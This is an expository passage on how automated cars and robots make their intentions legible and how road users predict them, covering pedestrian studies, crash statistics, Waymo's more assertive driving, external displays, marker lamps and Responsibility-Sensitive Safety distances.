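A robot can make the rest of its behaviour easier to predict by starting with an action that leaves only one sensible continuation, even if another start is more efficient. For a car that has to merge, braking firmly early on would rule out merging ahead, while holding its speed would leave open merging ahead or behind. Dragan reports that people seemed to find it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way.

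### Cars that signal with their movement

Drivers need to know whether another car will enter their lane or who will go first, but they rarely need to know its destination. Goyal and colleagues found something similar in a study of 45 people walking towards a robot in a hallway. They compared motion that showed the robot's destination with motion that showed which side it would pass on. People moved more smoothly when the robot showed its passing side, particularly when it could update its choice. Participants also found this robot more competent and less demanding to deal with.

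The most efficient lane change may look like ordinary driving until the car starts to cross the line. Moving to the edge of the lane a few seconds earlier is the equivalent of the slight bend towards the bottle. Human drivers do something similar at junctions. *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning* (2023) analyses recordings of left turns across other traffic and finds that drivers who went ahead often steered early and shifted sideways before the turn. Its planner restricts automated cars to trajectories that express intentions in this way.

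However, a clear signal can also be unwelcome. Lee, Britten and colleagues (2023), in *Coming In!*, put 14 people in the driver's seat in virtual reality and showed them four ways for an automated car to signal a lane change. Sideways movement was highly legible but also seemed aggressive. Kitahara, Saeki and Shidoji (2025), in *Behavioral and Psychological Responses of Drivers to Lane-Change Intrusions Ahead*, report from driving-simulator experiments that drivers were reluctant to accept a lane change when the other car pressed them or moved unnaturally. They conclude that automated cars should leave enough room and explicitly display what they are about to do, since a turn indicator alone isn't always enough.

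Dragan describes an automated car that edges towards a neighbouring lane to find out whether the driver there is attentive, because attentive drivers brake. That driver can't easily tell whether the car is changing lanes or just testing their reaction.

Yielding works in much the same way. A car that intends to let a pedestrian cross may lose least time by braking late, but until it brakes it looks like a car that intends to go first. Suppose slowing down early scores 1 point worse than the best plan if the car is going to yield, and 3 points worse if it is going first. A pedestrian who initially thought both equally likely would, after seeing the car slow down early, give yielding a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. In one of Dragan's examples, a car's objective favoured letting the other driver go first at a four-way stop, and its planner made it start to back up. This behaviour came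 from a model of how the other driver would react, and nobody had programmed it as a signal.

The evidence on legible driving is still thin. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, note that researchers mostly judge new driving software by measures such as collision avoidance and largely overlook how it affects human drivers. Experiments in real or staged traffic are needed to show whether pedestrians notice early braking.

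### Several observers at once

Legible motion takes extra time and distance, and sometimes brings the robot closer to obstacles. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to a scene, the legible path went much closer to it than people would expect, because that helped to show which of the two goals the robot was heading for. A car that brakes early for a pedestrian also delays its passengers and the drivers behind, who may not need the signal.

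Observers also see the movement from different places. Movement along a person's line of sight is hard to judge, so a pedestrian facing an oncoming car may notice it shifting sideways before slowing down, while someone watching from the side may notice the slowing first. Goyal and colleagues cite planners that keep the expressive part of a movement within a person's field of view. With several people around, however, the best movement for one may be nearly invisible to another.

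People's attention also varies. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing all costs by a number λ that is larger for more distracted people. In the yielding example, the pedestrian's 88% corresponds to λ = 1. With λ = 4, the same braking gives only 62%, and a completely inattentive pedestrian would stay at 50%. In their second hallway study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot didn't consistently reflect this.

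### Announcing parts of the plan

A robot that can speak or display text can reveal its goal without taking a detour. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, studied which parts of a plan such a robot should announce first. Their program picks the actions that best distinguish the robot's plan from the other plans a listener might consider. For example, "I will grab a red circle" is more informative than "I will reach the warehouses doors" because it fits fewer plans.

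Ten participants read a simulated warehouse robot's announcements of its planned actions. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. After each announcement, participants chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. When the most informative actions came first, they were right 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the actions were announced in reverse order, and nearly all of it when they were announced from the beginning.

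The advantage is large, but the informative announcements nearly stated the goal, since they usually began with the objects and the exit. The method also assumes that listeners know how the robot plans. Participants only had to identify the goal, so the study didn't test whether they could predict the rest of the route.

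## What road users can foresee from a vehicle's movement

A pedestrian at the kerb has very little time to work out what a car will do, since a car 50 metres away travelling at 50 km/h arrives in 3.6 seconds. Nobody has taught the pedestrian which features the car's objective contains. Most of the behaviour they have seen from such cars is routine, like keeping to a lane or stopping at a red light, and is consistent with almost any set of priorities.

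Road users may also meet several makes of automated vehicle that drive very differently. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes 120 runs in which the driving system Autoware.Universe followed another vehicle. In the median run, the smallest time gap it left while cruising was 8.5 seconds, whereas the assessment puts the upper end of normal at 2.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, those gaps are 118 and 31 metres. A driver used to pulling in ahead of cars like this would expect far too much room in front of a make that keeps a normal distance.

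Road users have some advantages over laboratory participants. They usually need to know only whether the car will stop or go, they can wait if they are unsure, and they can take a step and see how the car reacts. But this freedom makes their predictions hard to study, because a pedestrian who waits may expect the car to go first, have no idea what it will do, or just be polite. Most experiments record what people do in front of a car, and few ask what they think it will do next.

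### A car with a hidden driver

In an early field experiment, *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) made a car look driverless by hiding the driver in a costume that looked like an empty car seat and fitting the car with dummy sensors. They drove it around the Stanford campus and filmed 67 people, 49 at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle. Of the 30 they interviewed, 26 believed that the car was driving itself.

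The driver was cautious on the first day. On the second day, he approached faster, braked later and, after stopping, briefly started again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on the second day. Others slowed down or stopped when the car restarted, and looked for a driver. One person said they waited to see what the car would do, began to cross, then stopped because it seemed about to start.

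The interviewers asked people whether the car had done what they expected. Of the 22 who answered, 19 said yes, one said no and two had had no expectation. These answers are weak evidence that people could predict the car's behaviour, because the question came after the event, as it did for Dragan and colleagues' tea-makers. Pedestrians also had the right of way at the crosswalk, so anyone who assumed that the car would obey the law would have been right most of the time.

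The study suggests that people treated the car like any other car, and that this worked until the car stopped and then started again. People elsewhere may react differently. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) reports a similar experiment with 130 people in the Netherlands, where pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a car with a hidden driver.

### What pedestrians judge from speed and braking

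*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares a simulated pedestrian with data on how people cross. People were more willing to cross in front of a car that would take longer to arrive. But when the arrival time was the same, they were generally more willing to cross in front of a faster car.

People crossing the road may be judging by an approaching car's distance. A car that is 4 seconds away is 33 metres away at 30 km/h and 56 metres away at 50 km/h. Both leave the same time to cross, but the faster car looks safer because it is farther away.

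Another possible cue is looming, the rate at which an approaching object grows in a person's view. For a car of width W at distance d and speed v, this rate is roughly Wv/d². If the car will arrive in T seconds, then d = vT, and the rate becomes

W / (vT²)

so a faster car looms less at the same arrival time. A car 1.8 metres wide and 4 seconds away grows by about 0.77 degrees per second at 30 km/h, but only 0.46 at 50 km/h. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) analyses recorded encounters and tentatively suggests that looming and signs of collision risk matter more to pedestrians than relative speed does.

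A pedestrian who understands the car's priorities perfectly can still make this kind of mistake. They may know that the car won't brake for someone who steps out late, but misjudge how late they are stepping out.

The same human data bear on whether early braking can show pedestrians that a car is yielding. When a fast car began braking earlier and stopped farther from the crosswalk, people started to cross sooner. When a faster and a slower car both stopped 4 metres away, people started sooner in front of the slower one. So pedestrians respond to early braking, but not necessarily because they infer that the car will wait. They may start sooner because a car that has already slowed down is less dangerous even if it doesn't yield.

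Experiments in virtual reality point to the same cues. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study in Leeds in which 20 people crossed a virtual one-lane road. The time gap and whether the car yielded influenced them most. Those who thought the car was automated were less likely to cross. In a Chinese online survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them. Neither study shows whether the cautious or the trusting people had more accurate expectations.

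An experiment can also remove the uncertainty that pedestrians face on a real street. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), participants walked across a virtual street in front of a car that approached at 30 km/h and signalled how confident it was about what they would do. The researchers varied the car's confidence and how it was signalled, but the car always stopped. This allows a clean comparison of signals, but it can't show whether people can tell a car that will stop from one that won't. A participant who noticed the pattern could also have crossed safely while ignoring the signals.

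#### The right prediction for the wrong reason

People can also learn to predict what a car will do in one place while being wrong about why it does it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes an automated car that reliably stopped beside a traffic cone. Its driver thought the cone made it stop. Signals from inside the planning software suggested instead that the car was responding as if a stopped vehicle were ahead, although there was none. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

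The driver's theory predicted every stop at that spot while the cone was there. It failed in the first new situation, and would probably have failed at other cones too. A pedestrian standing nearby would have had even less information, and might well have thought the vehicle was stopping to let them cross.

### Meeting automated cars at junctions

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed a virtual-reality experiment in which 50 licensed drivers met automated cars at a four-way junction with yield signs. The automated car matched its speed to the driver's so that both arrived at about the same time. One type of car always yielded, one never did, and a third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide whether to yield.

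Their counts of who crossed first give the following shares. The last column covers only trials in which the human driver clearly had the right of way.

| Automated car | Driver crossed first, all trials | Driver crossed first, with right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | 4 of 74 (5%) |
| Responds to the driver | 116 of 200 (58%) | 52 of 75 (69%) |
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | 61 of 75 (81%) |

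The most informative result is in the bottom row, where the car that always yielded still crossed first in 14 of the 75 trials in which the driver had the right of way. In those trials, the driver and the car were probably waiting for each other. Some drivers may have waited out of politeness, but a driver who was sure that the car would yield had little reason to wait.

The experiment measures prediction only indirectly, because drivers weren't asked what they expected. For example, when the car never yielded, nearly all drivers let it go first. They may have foreseen from its approach that it wouldn't yield, or they may have braked only when it failed to slow down.

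Broaddus and colleagues also fitted equations that predict how hard a driver will accelerate or brake from the recent positions of both cars, allowing for 3 seconds of observation and half a second of reaction time. The equations differed between the types of car. In one scenario, drivers braked when a yielding or responsive car passed close in front of them, but accelerated behind a car that never yielded, because that car cleared the junction quickly. Drivers can react this way without a theory of the car's priorities, by responding to how fast it is moving.

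The equations also fit less well than the reported errors may suggest. Broaddus and colleagues report a mean squared error below 1 for every group, out of a possible 4. But they scaled acceleration to run from −1 to 1, so always predicting zero would also give an error of at most 1. Most of the errors were well below 1, but they were about 0.6 in two groups with little data.

Merging can be just as confusing. In the study by Scarì and colleagues, one participant complained that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another mentioned abrupt changes of speed. Five of the 13 participants said they had taken the initiative, and seven described their reaction as more conservative. Drivers who can't predict a car may therefore leave it more room, in which case their confusion causes delay instead of a collision.

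### Cutting in ahead of a Waymo

Other drivers seem to expect automated cars to give way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars in ordinary traffic. Human drivers changed lanes in front of the Waymo car in 706 cases and in front of another human driver nearby in 3,172.

The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference remained when the comparison was limited to cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of a Waymo, at 9.1% compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers.

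Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know won't contest the gap, or they may have come to feel safer because it brakes reliably. In both cases drivers are predicting what the car will do, and their prediction is fairly good, since the Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h in the next two seconds while human drivers slowed by 1.4 km/h.

But the data don't establish that drivers were making this prediction. By the paper's definition of speed difference, a car cutting in ahead of a Waymo was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h for a car cutting in ahead of a human driver. A driver who is pulling away can safely accept a smaller gap, whoever is behind. The paper treats the larger difference as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to accommodate them, but it could equally explain why they needed less room. Comparing cases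 with similar speed differences would help to separate the two explanations, as would knowing how many of these drivers had noticed that the car was a Waymo.

### What rear-end crashes can show

If automated cars often stopped when other drivers expected them to keep going, we would expect more drivers to hit them from behind. At first sight, the crash data fit this expectation. Goodall, in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, notes that another vehicle struck the automated car from behind in 73% of its crashes, while rear-end collisions made up only 33% of all crashes in the United States.

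Recent federal figures show the same imbalance. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to June 2025. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated car was in front. When it had no safety driver, it was standing still in 78% of these cases, moving slowly at a steady speed in 13% and braking in 9%.

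These percentages are shares of crashes, so an automated car that hardly ever ran into anyone would have a high percentage of impacts from behind even if other drivers hit it no more often than they hit anyone else. We need the number of miles driven to find out whether other drivers hit automated cars more often.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made that comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo publishes its mileage, so they could compare about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas and years. They left out motorways and counted only the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The table covers two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

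| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars, although the interval just includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. The Waymo was the car in front in 13 of its 15 rear-end crashes, mainly because it rarely hit another car from behind (top row).

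Human drivers strike the vehicle ahead as often as they are struck from behind, because each rear-end crash between two cars has one in front and one behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses this one-to-one ratio as a baseline for all operators of automated vehicles, including those that don't publish their mileage. Among rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024 that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them.

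Jang points out that this comparison assumes abrupt braking doesn't make automated cars more likely to be hit from behind. To check, he compared how often the car in front was stationary when hit. This was true of 52% of the automated cars and 65% of the human-driven ones, and he sees no sign that abrupt braking biased the comparison. But a car that brakes too suddenly for the driver behind is usually still moving when it is hit, so abrupt braking could explain the lower share of stationary automated cars, and this check can't rule it out.

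The peer-reviewed paper *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) also gives some reason to look at braking. It compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,133 involving human drivers, and found that the automated vehicles were more likely to have slowed down beforehand. However, almost half of the automated vehicles had only driver assistance, with a person still responsible for the driving, so the result is a poor guide to driverless cars.

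#### Why crashes don't reveal expectations

Even a reliable crash rate wouldn't show what the driver behind had expected. Drivers can run into the car ahead without having predicted its movement wrongly, because they are looking at a phone, following too closely or driving on a wet road. Many of the automated cars in Wiacek's data were standing still, some at red lights, where anyone paying attention would have expected them to stop.

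A low crash rate does not show that people predict automated cars well. Suppose that drivers hit human-driven cars from behind 0.43 times per million miles, 0.03 from wrong predictions and 0.40 from other causes. Suppose also that with Waymo's cars, wrong predictions cause 0.10 crashes per million miles, but gentler driving reduces crashes from other causes to 0.16. The total would be 0.26, the rate that Teoh and colleagues found. Crashes caused by wrong predictions would have more than tripled while the total fell by 40%.

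Drivers also adapt to cars they know they can't predict. Someone who finds a car erratic may drop back, as some of Scarì and colleagues' participants did, and so avoid a crash. Crash records leave out the near misses and hard braking that would show how often people were surprised.

The written accounts are also weak evidence because the companies that operate the cars write them. Jang used a language model to classify, from these accounts, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only 7 of them. He concluded that the model had reproduced the operators' framing, and relied on the contact data instead. Contact data can show which bumper hit which, but not whether the driver behind expected the car to move off.

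To find misprediction, researchers would need to know what the following driver could see and where they were looking. They could then compare how quickly drivers react when an automated car and a human-driven car brake in the same way. If drivers who were watching the road reacted more slowly to the automated car, that would be good evidence that they hadn't expected it to brake.

### When a familiar car starts driving differently

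For years, Waymo's cars were known in San Francisco for their caution. They would wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, and other drivers could rely on the cars to let them in (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Wall Street Journal).

By late 2025, people were describing different behaviour from the cars. A driver saw two of them change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes. In September, police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. A regular passenger said that the cars now went around obstacles and passed closer to other cars than a human driver would.

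Waymo confirmed that the general change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that overly passive cars become disruptive. He gave the example of a car that is stuck behind a stopped delivery truck and will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a human driver would.

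It is less clear how much of the behaviour people noticed was part of this change. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking, and Waymo maintains that its cars come to a full stop at stop signs, although Bindley heard of one that apparently rolled through. The company hasn't said whether it changed the weight on delay, relaxed a rule or altered how the cars predict other people. Someone watching from the pavement can't tell which of these changes was made, and each could lead to different behaviour at the next junction.

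#### Whether old experience can mislead

In the clearest case, Marc Schreiber was walking over a crosswalk in front of a Waymo, and the car started to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. He told Bindley that this surprised him, and that he then thought the company must have made the programming more aggressive.

His surprise suggests that he had expected the old behaviour, while his next thought shows how quickly a person can revise an expectation. Suppose that he had given a change in the software a probability of 5%. Suppose also that the car would pull away so soon in 2% of such encounters under the old software and 50% under the new. By Bayes' rule, a single encounter raises the probability of a change to

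(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 57%

So one surprise can be enough, if the person is unharmed and recognises that the old car would hardly ever have done it.

Many encounters would give no such warning. Suppose the car used to wait until a pedestrian was 3 metres clear of its path, and now moves off when they are 1 metre clear. A pedestrian who walks briskly across may never notice the change, but one who drops their keys two metres clear of its path and turns back for them could step in front of a moving vehicle. As with the delivery robot, earlier experience misleads people only when they are between the old switching point and the new one, which may not happen for months.

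An update can also reach a whole fleet within weeks, so everyone's experience of those cars can go out of date at once. Human drivers in a city differ from one another, but the mix changes slowly, so a pedestrian's general idea of how they drive stays roughly right. A uniform fleet does have the benefit that whatever a person learns from one updated car applies to all the others running the same software.

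Waymo has argued that assertive driving makes its cars easier to predict. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, the company wants them to blend in. The argument is plausible for people who have never encountered a Waymo and expect it to behave like any other car, but less convincing for residents who had learned that Waymos wait. In the same report, engineering professor William Riggs describes a car that crept forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Human drivers do this too, but pedestrians in Rothenbücher and colleagues' study hesitated when a stopped car started to move.

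Crash figures can't show which effect is larger. Teoh and colleagues' data end in December 2024. Federal reporting thresholds rose in June 2025, so raw counts from before and after that date are not comparable. Waymo's own figures are cumulative. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 170 million miles, and the same percentage in September 2026, at 270 million miles.

If the human benchmark per mile stayed about the same, the reduction over the last 100 million miles would be roughly 80% to 84%. A spokeswoman had put the total at 100 million when Bindley's article appeared, so the cars drove those later miles after people had noticed the new style. This suggests that assertive driving didn't cause a large rise in injuries. The figures are a poor measure of surprise, though, because they don't include people who jump back from a moving car unharmed.

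### One-sided experience in traffic

Huang and colleagues' participants did worst at predicting a merge when they had seen only the opposite kind of merge. Residents who had only ever seen Waymos give way were in a similar position when the cars began to drive more assertively. Because they had seen many examples of the earlier behaviour, they might have been more confident in their predictions, and more often wrong, than a visitor who had never seen a Waymo.

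This is an inference. There seems to be no published traffic experiment that shows people only one of an automated car's strategies and then tests whether they can predict the other. Broaddus and colleagues' experiment included yielding and unyielding cars, but it compared how drivers reacted to each type and did not test how experience of one affected predictions about the other.

The parallel with the highway experiment is also imperfect, because there a single objective produced both merges from the start and participants had not seen one of them. In San Francisco, the cars changed, so residents' earlier predictions may have been right at the time. Road users also know that human drivers sometimes yield and sometimes don't, which could keep them from concluding that a Waymo always waits. If drivers do cut in closer because they expect a Waymo to give way, the rarity of gaps under 5 metres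 suggests that they don't rely completely on it yielding.

Researchers could test the idea in a simulator. One group of pedestrians would meet a car that yields ten times in a row, another would meet a car that yields five times and goes first five times, and a third would have no encounters. Everyone would then watch the first seconds of a new approach, predict whether the car will stop, and rate their confidence before seeing the rest. If the laboratory finding carries over, the first group should predict less accurately than the third when the car goes first. To separate the effect of one-sided examples from that of an update, the researchers would need to run the test twice, once with a car whose objective had always allowed both strategies and once with a car whose objective had changed after the tenth encounter.

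## What changes when road users are told how a vehicle will drive

Pedestrians in San Francisco had to find out for themselves that Waymo's cars had become more assertive. Companies could instead tell people how their cars drive. A car can display what it is doing or carry a lamp that shows it is driving itself, and its developer can publish the rules it follows. This information may help people predict what the car will do, but people may also take advantage of a car if they know how it will respond to them.

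### Displays on the outside of the car

Engineers have tried using text, flashing lights, projections, robotic eyes and sounds to show pedestrians what an automated car is about to do. According to *Designing Drone Interfaces to Assist Pedestrians Crossing Non-Signalised Roads* (2026), studies have found that these displays, known as external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), can improve crossing decisions and make people feel safer. But most studies have used only one car, as Ye, Li and colleagues point out in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026).

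Ye and colleagues had 45 people cross two lanes of automated cars in virtual reality, at a place without traffic lights. The cars drove at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and only those in one lane yielded. Some displays gave the pedestrian advice ("Walk" or "Stop"), while others described the car ("Braking" or "Driving").

| Cars with displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s |
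| Near lane only, advice | 7.6 s |
| Near lane only, description | 8.9 s |
| Far lane only, either kind | 9.1–9.5 s |
| Both lanes | 13.4–15.0 s |

Compared with no displays, displays in one lane shortened pedestrians' wait, but displays in both lanes lengthened it. Ye and colleagues interpret the longer wait as a sign of mental load. Some of it may have been good judgement, since a pedestrian who sees "Walk" on one car and "Stop" on another has a reason to hesitate.

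Displays on yielding cars also misled some people about the other lane, where the cars weren't yielding. Advice misled people more often than descriptions did, although participants rated advice as more useful and satisfying. A pedestrian can easily take "Walk" to mean that the whole street is clear, even though it applies only to the car displaying it.

The researchers counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at and waiting for cars that weren't yielding. Someone who checked quickly and crossed safely could therefore count as misled. The participants were all between 20 and 28, so the results may not hold for children or older people.

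A car's display can also be wrong about what the car will do. Ye and colleagues cite earlier researchers who warned that overly prescriptive messages may prompt people to cross too soon, even when it is unsafe. Suppose that half of all cars yield, that every yielding car displays "Walk", and that a fault makes 1% of the others display it too. About one "Walk" in 101 is then wrong. A pedestrian has a 61% chance of seeing 50 correct ones in a row, and by then may have stopped checking whether the car is slowing down.

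Advice is also risky when there are several pedestrians. A car that stops for one person may display "Walk" to another who is about to step into the path of a different car. The message "Braking" would be true for both, but each would still have to work out whether it was safe to cross.

### Lamps that mark a car as automated

A simpler signal is a lamp that shows only that a car is driving itself. The German motoring club ADAC argues that people won't be able to tell from a vehicle's appearance whether its occupant is driving. Automated vehicles respond poorly or not at all to human gestures, and gestures from a passenger in the driver's seat don't affect what the car does. A pedestrian who sees the lamp would know not to rely on a nod from the passenger.

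The more similarly automated cars drive, the more the lamp helps people predict their other behaviour. The same lamp would mark an Autoware car that stays far behind the vehicle ahead and another make that follows closely, and it would look the same even if a software update changed how a car drives.

#### What the law allows

In the United States, such lamps are still at the proposal stage. On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed a standard for optional cyan marker lamps, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. A car with the lamps would need at least one visible from the front, from each side and from the rear, and they couldn't be brighter than its parking lights, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. The comment period ended in late November. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV,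 Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA cites an international survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted to be able to identify automated vehicles by a lamp.

Some manufacturers have not waited for a federal standard. Mercedes-Benz got approval in 2023 to use turquoise lights on cars with its Drive Pilot system. The engineering body SAE International publishes voluntary guidelines, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025).

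According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a United Nations task force is drafting an international regulation under which the lamps would switch on automatically when the automated system is driving. France and Japan want the lamps to be visible from all directions, for pedestrians as well as the police, according to the site's *TF AVSR* (2025). Industry representatives oppose making them compulsory. In a position paper summarised in the site's *UN R48*, they argue that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit in the real world, and warn that the lamps could make vehicles targets for violence or cargo robbery. The task force has asked whether the lamps might conflict with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. It was still discussing comments on the draft in November 2026.

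The turquoise lamp is useful only if cars that can't drive themselves don't have one. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes cars in a Chinese shopping mall that had turquoise lights but only driver assistance, which requires a person to stay in charge. If such cars become common, a pedestrian who sees a turquoise light and a driver looking at a phone won't know whether the car is driving itself or the driver is neglecting the road.

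#### How people say they would react

China surveyed 4,865 people about the lamps and submitted the results to the UN task force in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 83.6% supported fitting them. Among pedestrians, 72.3% hesitated when they saw an automated vehicle. Among drivers, 64.0% agreed they would change lanes to avoid one, and 78.1% of cyclists agreed they would slow down.

These answers suggest that a label would make people more careful, at least at first. But few people are likely to admit in a questionnaire that they would cut in front of a cautious car. The hesitation also suggests that many pedestrians don't know how automated vehicles behave, in which case knowing that a car is automated doesn't help them much.

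### Publishing the limits a car obeys

A developer can be more specific by publishing a rule. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS defines safe distances and what a car must do when its distance is no longer safe. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that RSS is meant to guarantee that a car won't cause an accident, but not that it won't be in one.

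For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at its maximum rate B.

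The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third gives the distance it then needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. Because the formula assumes the worst case, the rear car doesn't have to predict whether the driver ahead will brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, a be 2 m/s², b be 4 m/s² and B be 8 m/s². Then

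d = 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1 ≈ 23 metres

which is a gap of about 1.6 seconds. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Minimum at 50 km/h | Minimum at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 23 m | 69 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 34 m | 91 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 14 m | 35 m |

A company that says only that its cars follow RSS has therefore revealed very little about the gap they will leave. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions that developers must at least consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Developers choose the values themselves, so two cars could both meet the standard and keep quite different distances.

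#### What a limit leaves open

Even with all the values, people would know only what the car should not do. A car with a minimum of 23 metres at 50 km/h could follow at 24 metres, or at the 118 metres that corresponds to Autoware's typical gap. In the notation used for objectives,

ξ* = arg max θ·φ(ξ), with ξ ranging over the trajectories in E that respect the limit

so the limit rules out some trajectories and the weights determine which of the others the car takes. Someone who knows the limit but not the weights can't tell whether the car will merge ahead or behind when both are safe.

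A published limit predicts a car's behaviour well when the car's other priorities push it up to that limit. For example, a car that gives a lot of weight to speed will probably stay close to the minimum following distance in heavy traffic. A car that gives speed less weight may never come near that minimum, and a driver who relied on the published figure would expect it to follow much more closely than it does.

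RSS also specifies a "proper response" when a situation becomes dangerous. If someone pulls in 8 metres ahead at the same speed, the car in the example must soon brake at 4 m/s² or more. The driver behind can therefore expect firm braking but can't predict how firm it will be. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that proper responses can be quite harsh and therefore uncomfortable. Once the situation is safe again, the car has more freedom. In the version that *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes, it may hold its speed or accelerate at any rate.

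### When people know that a car will yield

The rule that a car always yields to pedestrians is easy to understand without calculation. Millard-Ball (2018) argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* that people who know a car follows this rule will step out in front of it. He based his argument on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

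The payoffs below are illustrative. Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff first and the car passengers' payoff second. A short delay counts as −1.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The pedestrian does better by crossing if the car will yield and by waiting if it won't. The passengers do better if the car yields to a pedestrian who crosses and keeps going when the pedestrian waits. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one side gives way.

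Which one occurs depends on how sure the pedestrian is that the car will stop. If the probability that it won't is q, crossing has an expected payoff of −1,000q, while waiting always gives −1. The pedestrian should therefore cross if q is less than 1 in 1,000. Suppose 1 in 100 human drivers would fail to stop. Crossing then has an expected payoff of −10, so waiting is better. If only 1 in 10,000 automated cars would fail to stop, the expected payoff of crossing is −0.1, so crossing is better.

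This matches Millard-Ball's reasoning in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. On most streets today, he writes, pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they can't rule out a drunk or inattentive driver. With automated cars, they could cross "with impunity" as long as the car had enough room to brake. But however much weight its objective gives to pedestrians, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop, assuming a response time of half a second and braking at 8 m/s².

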